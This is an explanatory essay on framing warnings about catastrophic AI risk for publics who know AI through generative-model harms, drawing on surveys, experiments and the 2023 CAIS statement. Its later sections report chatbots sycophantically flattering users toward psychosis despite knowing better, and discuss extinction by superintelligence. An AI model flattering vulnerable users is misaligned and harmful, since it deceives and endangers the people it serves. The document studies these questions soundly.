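# How communicators frame catastrophic AI risk for audiences who know AI by the harms of generative models

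## Why a warning about catastrophe can sound like a complaint about generated text and images

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of basic institutions. Existential risk is narrower, covering only human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Researchers, campaigners and the heads of some AI companies have warned the public about both. Their warnings are usually about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks.

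Many of the people communicators address know AI as generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, audio, video or code from a prompt. They blame these systems for the unlicensed use of artists' work, for spam and deepfakes, for harmful chatbot conversations, and for slop, low-quality content that people generate with AI and publish in bulk. A listener with those harms in mind may take a warning about extinction as a forecast of more slop, or as an advertisement for these systems.

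Communicators who want to avoid this have mostly worked on how they frame their message. To frame an issue is to choose which aspect of it to stress, and so what it seems to be about. Suppose a company trains an image generator on paintings without asking the painters. One speaker can present this as theft, another as a threat to illustrators' wages, and a third as a sign of how quickly machines are picking up human skills. Listeners will want different things done about it depending on which speaker they hear.

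### An exchange on LessWrong

The difficulty came up in a short exchange on LessWrong, a web forum whose users have long discussed AI risk. In *Is principled mass-outreach possible, for AGI X-risk?*, Kross (2024) asked whether campaigners could honestly warn a mass audience about extinction from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Kross had in mind people who follow politics loosely or not at all, including non-voters who leave politics to others because they feel uninformed.

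Kross proposed telling these audiences that companies are trying to build something smarter than humans and that the leading experts disagree about the danger. Under this argument, slowing down for nothing would be a smaller mistake than rushing ahead and possibly causing human extinction, so a person needs no technical knowledge to ask for a halt until somebody understands what is going on. Kross liked the argument partly because its main point holds even if a critic finds a wrong detail, which matters if the first version people hear sets the terms for later discussion.

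A commenter, Rana Dexsin, doubted that people would listen to a warning about catastrophic AI risk. In the less technical, left-leaning circles that Dexsin knew, people stopped listening as soon as a speaker implied that the technology had any substance. At best, they took the speaker to mean that the "flood of theft and soulless" material would get worse. Quieter acquaintances worried that institutions were giving AI responsibilities it could not yet handle. They ended the conversation at any hint of more-than-human intelligence, before the speaker could explain that the warning was about the future.

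Dexsin called the comment "mostly observation through heavy fog of war, partly speculation". It deserves no more weight than that, because it is one person's impression of acquaintances, without a count of how many reacted in each way.

Dexsin also described a second group, people who occasionally make AI pictures and have no strong feelings about it, and feared that persuading them might backfire. The extinction argument could get mixed up with complaints that spread more easily, such as "art theft", either by accident or because opponents encouraged the confusion. Some would then adopt those complaints, others would reject the speaker for sounding like the complainers, and the rest would keep quiet about using AI.

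Kross replied that the target had always been this second group, people who use ChatGPT for fun or work or who see AI as one more thing in the headlines. Dexsin conceded the point, but it settles only whom to address and doesn't resolve the fear of a merger. Kross's argument also has a gap, since it can persuade only people who accept that extinction is one of the possible mistakes. Someone who thinks the systems are feeble won't accept that, however lopsided the stakes. Kross wanted a study of what non-voters know and why they stay at home, but neither writer had data.

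### Three responses that call for different remedies

Several reactions run together in Dexsin's report, and a speaker who wants to answer them has to take them apart.

A person who hears a warning about catastrophe as a complaint about "more theft" has mistaken its subject. This is called assimilation, which means interpreting a message as closer to one's existing beliefs than it is. The speaker can check for it by asking the listener to repeat the claim, and can correct it by stating the subject more clearly.

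The hype objection is that warnings about powerful AI serve as advertising or lobbying for AI companies. It concerns the speaker, so a person can raise it even if they fully understand the warning. Aftermath, a site that covers video games and the internet, credits the technology journalist Brian Merchant with the observation that most talk about AI works as advertising. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs the AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme at the University of Cambridge, explained the suspicion in *The left is missing out on AI*, a February 2026 essay by Dan Kagan-Kans for Transformer. When company heads say that their technology might destroy the world and then go on building it, he said, newcomers conclude that they are either psychopaths or insincere. A more vivid account of AI's powers won't persuade such a listener and may confirm the suspicion. Knowing who the speaker is, who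 pays them and what they want done would help more.

The distraction objection is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI does now. A listener may trust the speaker and follow the argument but still object for this reason. Researchers have tested whether attention does shift in this way.

Addressing one of these responses can make another worse. Opening with stolen artwork may satisfy listeners who worry that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, but it also encourages everyone else to think the whole talk is about stolen artwork. Talking only about superintelligence makes the subject clear, but it also makes the talk sound more like a sales pitch.

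### Assimilation in social judgement theory

The term assimilation comes from social judgement theory, which the psychologists Sherif and Hovland set out in *Social judgment* (1961). According to the theory, people judge a message by its distance from their own position. If the message is fairly close to that position, they see it as closer than it is, which is assimilation. If it is far away, they see it as even further away and reject it, which is called contrast.

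Sherif, Taub and Hovland, in *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments*, illustrated these two effects with a forecast about atomic power. A man who expects peaceful atomic power within five years learns that experts expect it to take at least ten. He may raise his own estimate to six or seven years. Under other conditions, he dismisses the experts and holds to his estimate more firmly than before. The example describes what happens to the man's own opinion, but the theory applies the same idea to what he thinks the experts believe.

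Dexsin's two groups of sceptics fit this pattern fairly well. Those who expected more theft took the warning to be closer to their own complaint than it was. The others, who thought AI was unfit for the work it already does, found a claim about superhuman ability so remote that they stopped listening.

*Personal Involvement, Social Judgment, and Action* linked greater personal involvement in an issue to stronger contrast effects and to smaller changes of attitude after short messages. By that account, an illustrator who has lost commissions to an image generator should be harder to move with a short video than a casual user is. But the theory gives no safe rule for how bold the message should be. *On the Relevance of Social Psychology* describes a 1969 review by Kiesler, Collins and Miller of the experiments. In some, people changed their minds more the further the message was from their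 own view, while in others moderately distant messages worked best.

Social judgement theory deals with positions along a single scale, such as a number of years. A person who hears a warning about extinction and thinks of stolen art has instead put the message in the wrong category. The closest precedent for this mistake comes from research on climate change.

### The precedent of global warming and the ozone hole

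Around 1990 the American public knew about two separate atmospheric problems. People had first heard that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers had used in spray cans and other products, were thinning the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. They had later heard that carbon dioxide from burning fuel was trapping heat.

Willett Kempton's 1990 paper *American Lay Conceptions of Global Warming* reports on 14 long interviews, two of them pilots, mostly held in a mixed New Jersey township. Ten of the 12 people in the main group had heard of the greenhouse effect, close to the 79% in a national survey. The most common error in their answers was to treat global warming as part of ozone depletion or a result of it. Education did little to prevent such errors. A college graduate in a pilot interview, who talked with scientists about the subject, said that burning fossil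 fuels changes the climate by making the ozone layer disappear.

In one interview, Kempton saw a man confuse the greenhouse effect with ozone depletion. The man, whom he calls John, said at the start that he knew nothing about a warming trend. The interviewers then gave him a short talk that mentioned the greenhouse effect about eight times and ozone once, only to say that they would not be discussing it. Soon afterwards they asked him about cars that would not add to the greenhouse effect, and he answered that gasoline makers had already changed the formula to "cut down the ozone effect". This is a single case, but it suggests that telling an audience "this is not about chatbots" may not prevent a similar confusion.

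The research only partly supports the claim, often added to retellings of this episode, that the public wanted to fight global warming by banning aerosol cans. Kempton's table of possible policies includes an end to aerosol use, which he marks as irrelevant in the United States. *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion*, a teaching page from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, dates the American ban on such cans to October 1978, more than a decade before the interviews. Bostrom, Morgan and colleagues (1994), in *What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?*, found that people often named spray cans as a main cause of warming, along with cars, industry and pollution in general. The same people mostly proposed broad pollution controls, with few links to carbon dioxide or energy use.

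The companion paper, *What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?* (Read, Bostrom and colleagues, 1994), reports a follow-up questionnaire given to two groups of well-educated laypeople. The researchers judged the two most critical errors to be confusing climate change with ozone depletion and failing to distinguish what affects the climate from good environmental practice in general.

So the practical effect of the confusion was less specific than the aerosol story suggests. People supported sensible measures that didn't address the main cause. *Got gas?*, by Bostrom, Crosman and colleagues, also connects people's beliefs about causes with the actions they propose. By 2008 fewer people brought up air pollution, and only 9% volunteered reducing pollution as a way for the United States to address climate change, a smaller share than before. Similarly, someone who hears a warning about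 superintelligence might call for labels on generated images. The labels might be a good idea, but companies could still go on building more capable systems.

Estimates of how long such confusion lasts depend on who is asked, and probably on how the question is put. Reynolds, Bostrom and colleagues (2010), in *Now what do people know about global climate change?*, gave the 1992 questionnaire to a similarly well-educated group in 2009, after years of heavy news coverage, and found that respondents rarely mentioned ozone depletion as a cause. Yet Grist (2010) reported a Yale study in which two-thirds of Americans thought aerosol spray causes global warming, and about 43% agreed that warming would ease if people stopped punching holes in the ozone layer with rockets. The Yale study surveyed Americans in general rather than the well educated, and it is easier to agree with a cause that a pollster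 supplies than to name one unprompted.

Kempton's interviewees readily accepted that human activity could change the weather, and some already blamed space shots or atomic tests. That older belief distorted the new idea but also made it easier to accept. Bridging means opening with harms the audience already recognises and moving from them to catastrophic risk. Its advocates are counting on the familiar harms to make that risk easier to accept in a similar way.

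### The view that AI is only autocomplete

Many of the reactions that Dexsin described rest on the sceptical view that a language model does nothing more than predict text. The model works out from the text so far which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the process. The writer Cory Doctorow calls the result "spicy autocomplete". In his Transformer essay, Kagan-Kans found versions of this view in *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *N+1*, and in a social media post with more than 70,000 likes.

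Kagan-Kans traces it largely to Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington. In a 2021 paper, Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" for systems that produce fluent language without knowing what it refers to. Bender argues that meaning lies in the connection between words and things in the world. The training data consist only of strings of words, so a system trained on them has no access to that connection, and the training "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning", in words that Kagan-Kans quotes. She says "in principle" because she thinks the limit comes from what a language model is, so a larger model would have it too.

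Bender's second argument is that a question such as whether AI understands sounds ridiculous as soon as "AI" is replaced with "mathy maths", or with SALAMI, a mock acronym for Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences. This suggests that people took the question seriously because of the word "intelligence". In *The AI Con* (2025) she and Alex Hanna extend the argument to the money behind AI, and call artificial intelligence "a con: a bill of goods you are being sold". They expect it to make people's jobs worse without being able to replace them. Bender does accept some narrow uses of machine learning, such as spell-checkers.

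People who think "intelligence" is a sales term when applied to AI will almost automatically dismiss a warning about superintelligence as even bigger hype.

Kagan-Kans answers that describing how something works does not settle how much it matters. Carbon dioxide warms the planet because its molecules absorb infrared radiation, even though its 0.04% share of the atmosphere sounds too small to have that effect. Predicting the next word sounds trivial too, but doing it well across an enormous range of text may require a system to form some representation of what the text is about. He adds that next-word prediction is becoming an outdated description, since developers now also train models to give answers people prefer and to work through problems in steps. In response to Bender's renaming test, he says that whether mathy maths can help people make better decisions is a perfectly good question,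 and that the answer is almost certainly yes.

The comparison with carbon dioxide is the strongest of these points because it doesn't depend on a theory of meaning. His suggestion about inner representations is weaker as stated, because he calls it likely but cites no experiment.

Events have gone against one forecast that often accompanies the view of AI as autocomplete. In the autumn of 2025, *N+1* predicted that AI's pace of improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall". Within weeks, in November 2025, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released Gemini 3, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5. In Kagan-Kans's judgement, these models made AI capable of changing daily life. No release could refute Bender's claim about meaning, because it is a claim about what is possible in principle. But a warning about catastrophe does not depend on whether AI understands meaning, since a program that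 could break into a power grid would do the same damage either way.

Brian Merchant replied to Kagan-Kans in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He pointed to polls in which Americans are more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, coalitions that have blocked data centres, support for regulation in New York, Colorado and California, and public sympathy for the actors and screenwriters who struck in 2023. He suspected that people who call the left ignorant want to change the terms of the debate. The two writers are largely addressing different questions. Merchant is counting political successes, while Kagan-Kans is complaining about beliefs on what the technology can do, and a movement can succeed politically even if its beliefs about the technology are wrong.

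Left-wing critics do not all share the autocomplete view either. In a conversation published by the Carnegie Endowment, Merchant declined to call AI useless and said few people dispute that it can write code. Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, found Merchant's rebuttal persuasive but still mostly sided with Kagan-Kans. But the older complaint is still current. In July 2026 the media scholar Olivier Jutel (2026), in *Left-Bashing in the AI Bubble*, called the industry a "monstrous waste of money and resources" that depends on monopolising human intellectual and creative work.

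Some listeners understand the warning and reject it. Bender, for example, has a worked-out reason to think that language models are the wrong kind of thing to worry about in that way, so framing the warning more clearly gives her nothing new to consider. A communicator who treats her readers as confused will probably annoy them. Persuading them would take evidence about what the systems can do, or an argument that the danger does not depend on whether the systems understand.

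### What 960 Americans noticed about generative AI

Magazine essays and forum comments show little about how many people hold these views. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 people in the United States, recruited through the research platform Prolific. They wrote 24 scenarios covering 12 kinds of failure by Waso, a chatbot they invented so that opinions about ChatGPT would not affect the answers. In one, a cook asks for a nut-free recipe for an allergic friend, and Waso suggests one with a cereal that contains nuts. In another, Waso cites a nonexistent local law that entitles the user to move a fence two feet. Eight specialists checked which failure each scenario represented.

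Li and colleagues found that participants came up with "a rich array of perceived risks" across the different situations, whereas earlier research had suggested that many people know only a narrow set of AI's risks to society. The method may explain some of the difference, since a concrete story about a nut allergy prompts more ideas than an abstract question.

Participants widely recognised failures that show in the output, such as invented facts, but were often unaware of failures in how developers collect and use data. The charge of theft that Dexsin reported is about data collection. If many Americans do not think of that problem unprompted, the circles where people take every mention of AI to mean theft may be unusual, and Kross's wider audience may be less committed to that frame than Dexsin feared. This inference is loose because the data scenarios involved a paywalled news article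 and a stranger's contact details, not a painter's work.

The scenarios also stay close to everyday use. They show that people can think of many ways a chatbot could fail a cook, a student or a homeowner. Li and colleagues did not test how the same people would interpret a warning about extinction, or whether they would think it was about more chatbot failures.

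## The 2023 extinction statement and the objection that it distracts

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence warning about extinction. It said that lowering the risk of AI causing human extinction "should be a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. The list of signatories in CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also includes professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, but no leaders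 from Meta.

Two months earlier the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in the development of the largest models. Few people from the leading AI companies signed it. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, recalled that Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The CAIS statement did not ask for a pause, and Altman signed it. Meyer suspected that company heads liked a text that played up the power of their technology and left their options open.

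### What the brevity gained and what it left out

Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who share a general worry but disagree about particular risks and remedies. He said a list of 30 policies would have diluted the message. He also told Fortune that readers of a longer text can lose the main point or object to small details.

According to its preamble, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also aims to create common knowledge that a growing number of experts take the most severe risks seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. Hendrycks believed many people in the field had voiced their fears only in private, while their colleagues thought there were just a handful of "doomers". A list of names corrects that impression better than an explanation does, so the one-sentence statement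 suited experts who already knew the argument but hesitated to voice it.

The one-sentence statement doesn't explain how AI could kill everyone, when this might happen, what anyone should do about it, or what kind of AI it means. In the press release, CAIS wrote of "advanced, future AI systems" and called it crucial to address the harms that people already suffer from AI. Hendrycks named misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks. But the statement spread more widely than these additions, and Roose's report quoted it without them. Readers who knew AI as ChatGPT had to work out for themselves how a chatbot could be comparable to nuclear war.

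At least one signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier, was surprised by the headlines about extinction. He wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that same week that he did not think AI could drive humanity extinct. He thought it posed a risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and he had taken the statement to mean that. This looks like assimilation by an expert, even though the statement used the word "extinction". The comparison was meant to convey how large the danger is, but he used it to scale the danger down to a level he already accepted.

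### Why some Americans disagreed

There is little evidence of what people outside the field thought of the statement. The best comes from Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a follow-up to a survey in which 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The research organisation recruited another 1,101 American adults through Prolific, asked whether they agreed, had them briefly explain why, and analysed the answers of the 342 who disagreed.

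Lance Bush sorted these answers into themes, and David Moss reviewed and coded them a second time. One answer could fall under several themes. The coders counted only what a person had written, so "AI is nothing to worry about" did not count as a denial that AI would cause extinction.

| Theme | Share of the 342 answers | An answer of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | "I think there are much more pressing issues than AI" |
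| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown." |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | "It is unlikely to happen anytime soon." |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% | "AI will always rely on humans." |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | "I think AI technology should be embraced." |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% | "I don't think that AI can have consciousness." |
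| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% | "how it could possibly achieve it without a physical body" |

Many people objected to the comparison itself. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." Moss points out that "alongside" is ambiguous. A reader may take it to mean that AI is exactly as important as nuclear war, that it belongs in roughly the same class, or only that it deserves some place on the list. Someone who rejects the equal ranking might still support action against the risk.

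Others brought up climate change, which the statement does not mention. Among respondents younger than the median age, 43.3% said that other priorities mattered more, compared with 27.8% of the older half. Rethink Priorities had not planned this comparison and wants a larger study to confirm it. Meyer had asked one signatory, the environmentalist Bill McKibben, whether he risked taking attention away from the climate. McKibben replied that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, and hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time.

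The survey doesn't show how many people disagreed because they thought AI's present harms should come first, since the researchers had no separate code for that view. The view appears in a few of the answers that Moss quotes. One person was more afraid of governments using AI on their own people, another thought AI ethics was undervalued, and a third mentioned the controversy over Replika, a companion chatbot. No quoted answer mentions artists or copied work.

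Respondents more often cited familiar products as proof that AI is weak. One could not get Siri to take dictation reliably. Another wrote that AI was "just taking information and rewriting it", and a third thought that chatbots' tendency to invent facts would probably keep AI from ever being in a position to cause extinction. These people judged the warning by the AI they knew in 2023. They are more like Dexsin's acquaintances who thought AI wasn't good enough for the work it already does than like those who heard another complaint about theft.

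People who took the statement for a complaint about chatbots may well have agreed with it, and Rethink Priorities did not code the answers of those who agreed. Moss gives "It has a lot of risk potential, so it should be taken seriously" as a typical answer, which someone worried about either extinction or fake images could have written. Moss also warns that the reasons people gave for disagreeing may be rationalisations, and that a person might keep objecting after a communicator had answered the stated objection.

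### The case that talk of extinction distracts

Critics raised the distraction objection as soon as the statement appeared. Meyer wrote that even a one-sentence statement could shift attention from propaganda and bias to possible long-term risks. Emily Bender tweeted that people should worry about the "real harms" that corporations do in the name of AI, not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. In June 2023 the journal Nature ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

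The objection is much stronger as a claim about institutions than as a claim that people can worry about only one thing at a time, which is fairly weak. A parliament has limited time for laws on AI, and a foundation has a fixed budget. Officials, funders and editors also take cues from each other about what matters, so a warning from famous scientists can change what all of them work on. If they turn their attention to extinction, that hurts people whom biased systems already refuse loans or jobs, and who already had trouble getting a hearing. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, argued in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts money and legislators' attention.

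Expertise is scarce too. Hanna and Bender complained in Scientific American that too many publications on AI come from corporate laboratories, or from academic groups that receive a disproportionate share of industry funding, and that policy needs better science. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy people in the global North are choosing which danger counts as the most important while people in countries such as Kenya already suffer from misinformation. The British House of Lords did not rule out catastrophe, but the same article reports that it called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from cyber attacks, disinformation, terrorist content and material showing child sexual exploitation.

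*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) restates the objection as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has effects such as increasing hype, investment and the prominence of technology executives. The second is that these effects draw attention away from present harms. The paper questions both premises. ChatGPT may have caused the rise in investment, and faster development may then have raised concern about existential risk, rather than the concern driving the investment. Executives who resist regulation and promise to regulate themselves can distract from present harms, but they may owe their prominence to something other than talk of extinction.

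The paper concedes that a warning could distract to some extent if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that do not yet exist, and explicitly plays down present harms. The CAIS sentence is abstract, and CAIS meant it to be about future systems. But it does not play down present harms, and Hendrycks said at the time that societies can manage several risks at once.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses the Nature editorial, asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. It recommends a coordinated approach. This will do little to persuade someone who thinks that time and money are fixed. The two worries may compete, or one may strengthen the other by making people more alert to AI in general, and only evidence can show which happens.

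### The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi

The main test of this question, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), reports three online experiments on the public, with 10,800 participants in all. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi, both political scientists, preregistered the experiments, meaning they recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data.

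The researchers assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, each with a short opening text. A second read five about immediate risks, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups would read about different topics in writing of similar quality.

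Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Across the three studies Hoes and Gilardi recorded 19 outcomes, among them support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition, but the test of distraction rests on three kinds of rating:

- Capability, or how likely it is that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem.
- Likelihood, or how likely the outcome is within the next ten years.
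- Impact, or how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

The table gives the estimated effect of reading the existential headlines, in points on the rating scale. The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually accept a result when the P value is below 0.05. A few results will look convincing by chance when researchers test many hypotheses, so Hoes and Gilardi also adjusted the P values for the number of tests.

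| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
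| Capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower any rating of immediate harms, and most of the estimates are slight increases. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. Study 3 did not reproduce this fall, and its result deserves more weight because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement, whereas participants in Study 2 rated one statement of each kind. But Study 3 had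 no British participants, so the fall may have come from the British participants in Study 2.

Participants in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. This was true whichever headlines they had read. Bias, misinformation and job losses were among their most pressing concerns.

They rated the impact of existential and immediate risks as roughly equal, which is odd if they were picturing human extinction. They may have been imagining something much less severe, or perhaps most people rate every serious harm near the top of a ten-point scale. Kross's argument for a halt depends on listeners seeing extinction as far worse than the losses from slowing down, and there is little sign of that in these ratings.

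None of the 19 outcomes measured what participants thought the headlines were warning them about, but there is some indirect evidence. Ratings of existential and immediate risks formed separate clusters in a statistical analysis, so participants distinguished the two when the questionnaire spelled them out. That doesn't show how they would retell a headline in their own words. In Study 1, the existential headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to do immediate harm. Readers may have concluded that AI is powerful in general, or they may have taken the headlines as warnings of more misinformation.

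Bridging depends on the opposite effect, in which hearing about present harms raises concern about catastrophe. The group that read headlines about immediate harms could show whether this happens. Hoes and Gilardi chart this group's ratings beside the others but do not report an estimate of the effect. Someone could calculate one from their published data, but it would only partly test bridging, because a speaker who uses bridging goes on to explain the catastrophe, and no group in these experiments read both kinds of headline.

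The experiments have other limits. Five headlines are limited exposure, and most participants had probably seen warnings about AI before 2024, so the control group was not new to the subject. The headlines read like ordinary news, so the experiments did not test how people respond to a company head or campaigner whose motives they might suspect. They also measured only questionnaire answers, and a shift of a quarter of a point may not lead to any action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation. Hoes was more cautious than the title of her paper. She told the University of Zurich, where she and Gilardi did the research, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

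### Lawmakers and funders

These experiments barely address the objection as it applies to institutions, because a person can worry about two things at once more easily than a committee can schedule two bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but treats the effect on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators as an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

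Both sides can cite events from the second half of 2023. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe. The organisers said that other national and international bodies were better placed to handle misinformation, bias and automation. But President Biden's October executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its 2021 grant, and in November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. None of this shows what these governments and foundations would have done if nobody had warned of extinction.

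The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI, once held the distraction objection. When Hoes and Gilardi published their paper, he said he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier for other reasons. He considered the effect on individual opinion separately from the effect on the coalitions that lobby for policy, and thought neither fear had come true. He cited the executive order, on which people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms had benefited from each other's efforts even though they were mostly unwilling to work together.

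## Presenting superintelligence as a separate subject: a book and a public statement

The CAIS sentence warned of extinction but did not specify what kind of AI would cause it. In the autumn of 2025, a book and a public statement attributed the danger to superintelligence, which nobody has built yet. A listener who accepts this has no reason to interpret the warning as a forecast of more slop, and someone who thinks chatbots are feeble can consider it without changing that opinion.

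### What the book's authors tell readers about ChatGPT

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that the present course towards superintelligence will kill everyone. The book became a New York Times bestseller, according to *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), the introduction to a video about the book by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. The book's title does not mention AI, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained that "it" means "sufficiently powerful AI" in a blog post about a draft, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

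Soares and Yudkowsky answer common questions at length on the book's website. *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?* begins with "No". They write that they are worried about coming advances, and that Yudkowsky has worked on the problem since 2001 and Soares since 2013, long before ChatGPT. They then quote company heads who say they are aiming for superintelligence or for machines smarter than Nobel Prize winners, and list the tens of billions of dollars these companies are spending on data centres. They write that the companies "aren't setting out to make chatbots" and that chatbots are "a pit stop along the way".

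The authors treat ChatGPT and superintelligence as different kinds of machine but products of the same research. This lets a reader dislike or ignore ChatGPT and still see why its existence matters. Their terms also keep the two apart. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, on the book's website, explains that they usually avoid the phrase "artificial general intelligence" because ChatGPT may or may not qualify, depending on the definition. "Superintelligence" avoids this ambiguity because people don't generally think they have already used one.

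### Chatbots as evidence about control

Soares and Yudkowsky still need evidence from present systems, and they use a harm that people already associate with chatbots. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, also on the book's website, collects press reports from 2025 of people who became delusional during long conversations with chatbots. In one, a mechanic who had been using ChatGPT for troubleshooting came to believe that he had brought it to life.

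A reader could easily take this as a warning that chatbots will drive more people mad. The authors try to prevent that by stating that their point is not that AI does small social harms now "and thus might have larger social harms later". They draw a different conclusion, in three steps:

- Chatbots readily agree, when someone asks, that flattering a person on the edge of psychosis is wrong, and they can describe how to avoid it.
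- In long conversations they flatter such people anyway, so knowing what is right does not reliably govern what they do.
- The companies were embarrassed and tried to stop this behaviour, but it continued for months.

For the third step they follow OpenAI's attempts to fix sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of flattering its user. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update that made its GPT-4o model noticeably more sycophantic. Within three days it had changed the model's standing instructions to tell it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Flattery and delusional conversations continued into the summer. The authors argue that developers grow an AI by training it and do not design its goals, so they can't count on getting the goals they wanted. A company that had this problem with a superintelligence would, the authors argue, have no chance to try again.

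They expect the objection that some users would have become ill anyway, since ChatGPT had close to 200 million daily users and about 3% of people have a psychotic episode at some time in their lives. They answer with an imaginary man called John, who agrees that flattery inflames psychosis but still flatters his vulnerable friends. They argue that nobody should give John great power, however fragile his friends already were. The answer works because the argument is about how the chatbot behaves, so the number of people it harmed matters little.

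It is less clear what should count against the argument. A note on the same page records OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies in less than 6% of targeted tests, down from 14.5%. The authors expect companies to suppress the problem eventually but regard this as treating a symptom, since the underlying strangeness would remain. They may be right, but if failure to fix a chatbot supports their case and success doesn't weaken it, a sceptic will want to know what result would weaken it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint in the title of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, posted on the website of the AI company Mechanize in reply to the book.

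### The book's answers to "hype" and "what about now?"

The authors' main answer to the hype objection is that the motives of company heads have no bearing on how a smart machine would behave. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status and raise investment?*, another page on the book's website, grants that executives may exploit talk of danger to sell their products. The authors say they warned Sam Altman and Elon Musk that the idea of OpenAI seemed foolish before the two co-founded it. They also point out that in 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but when he spoke to Congress in 2023 he left it out and listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects instead.

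Altman's list is mostly harms the public already knew, which counts against the view that companies always use warnings of catastrophe as advertising. But he also signed the CAIS statement in 2023, so his record doesn't clearly support either side.

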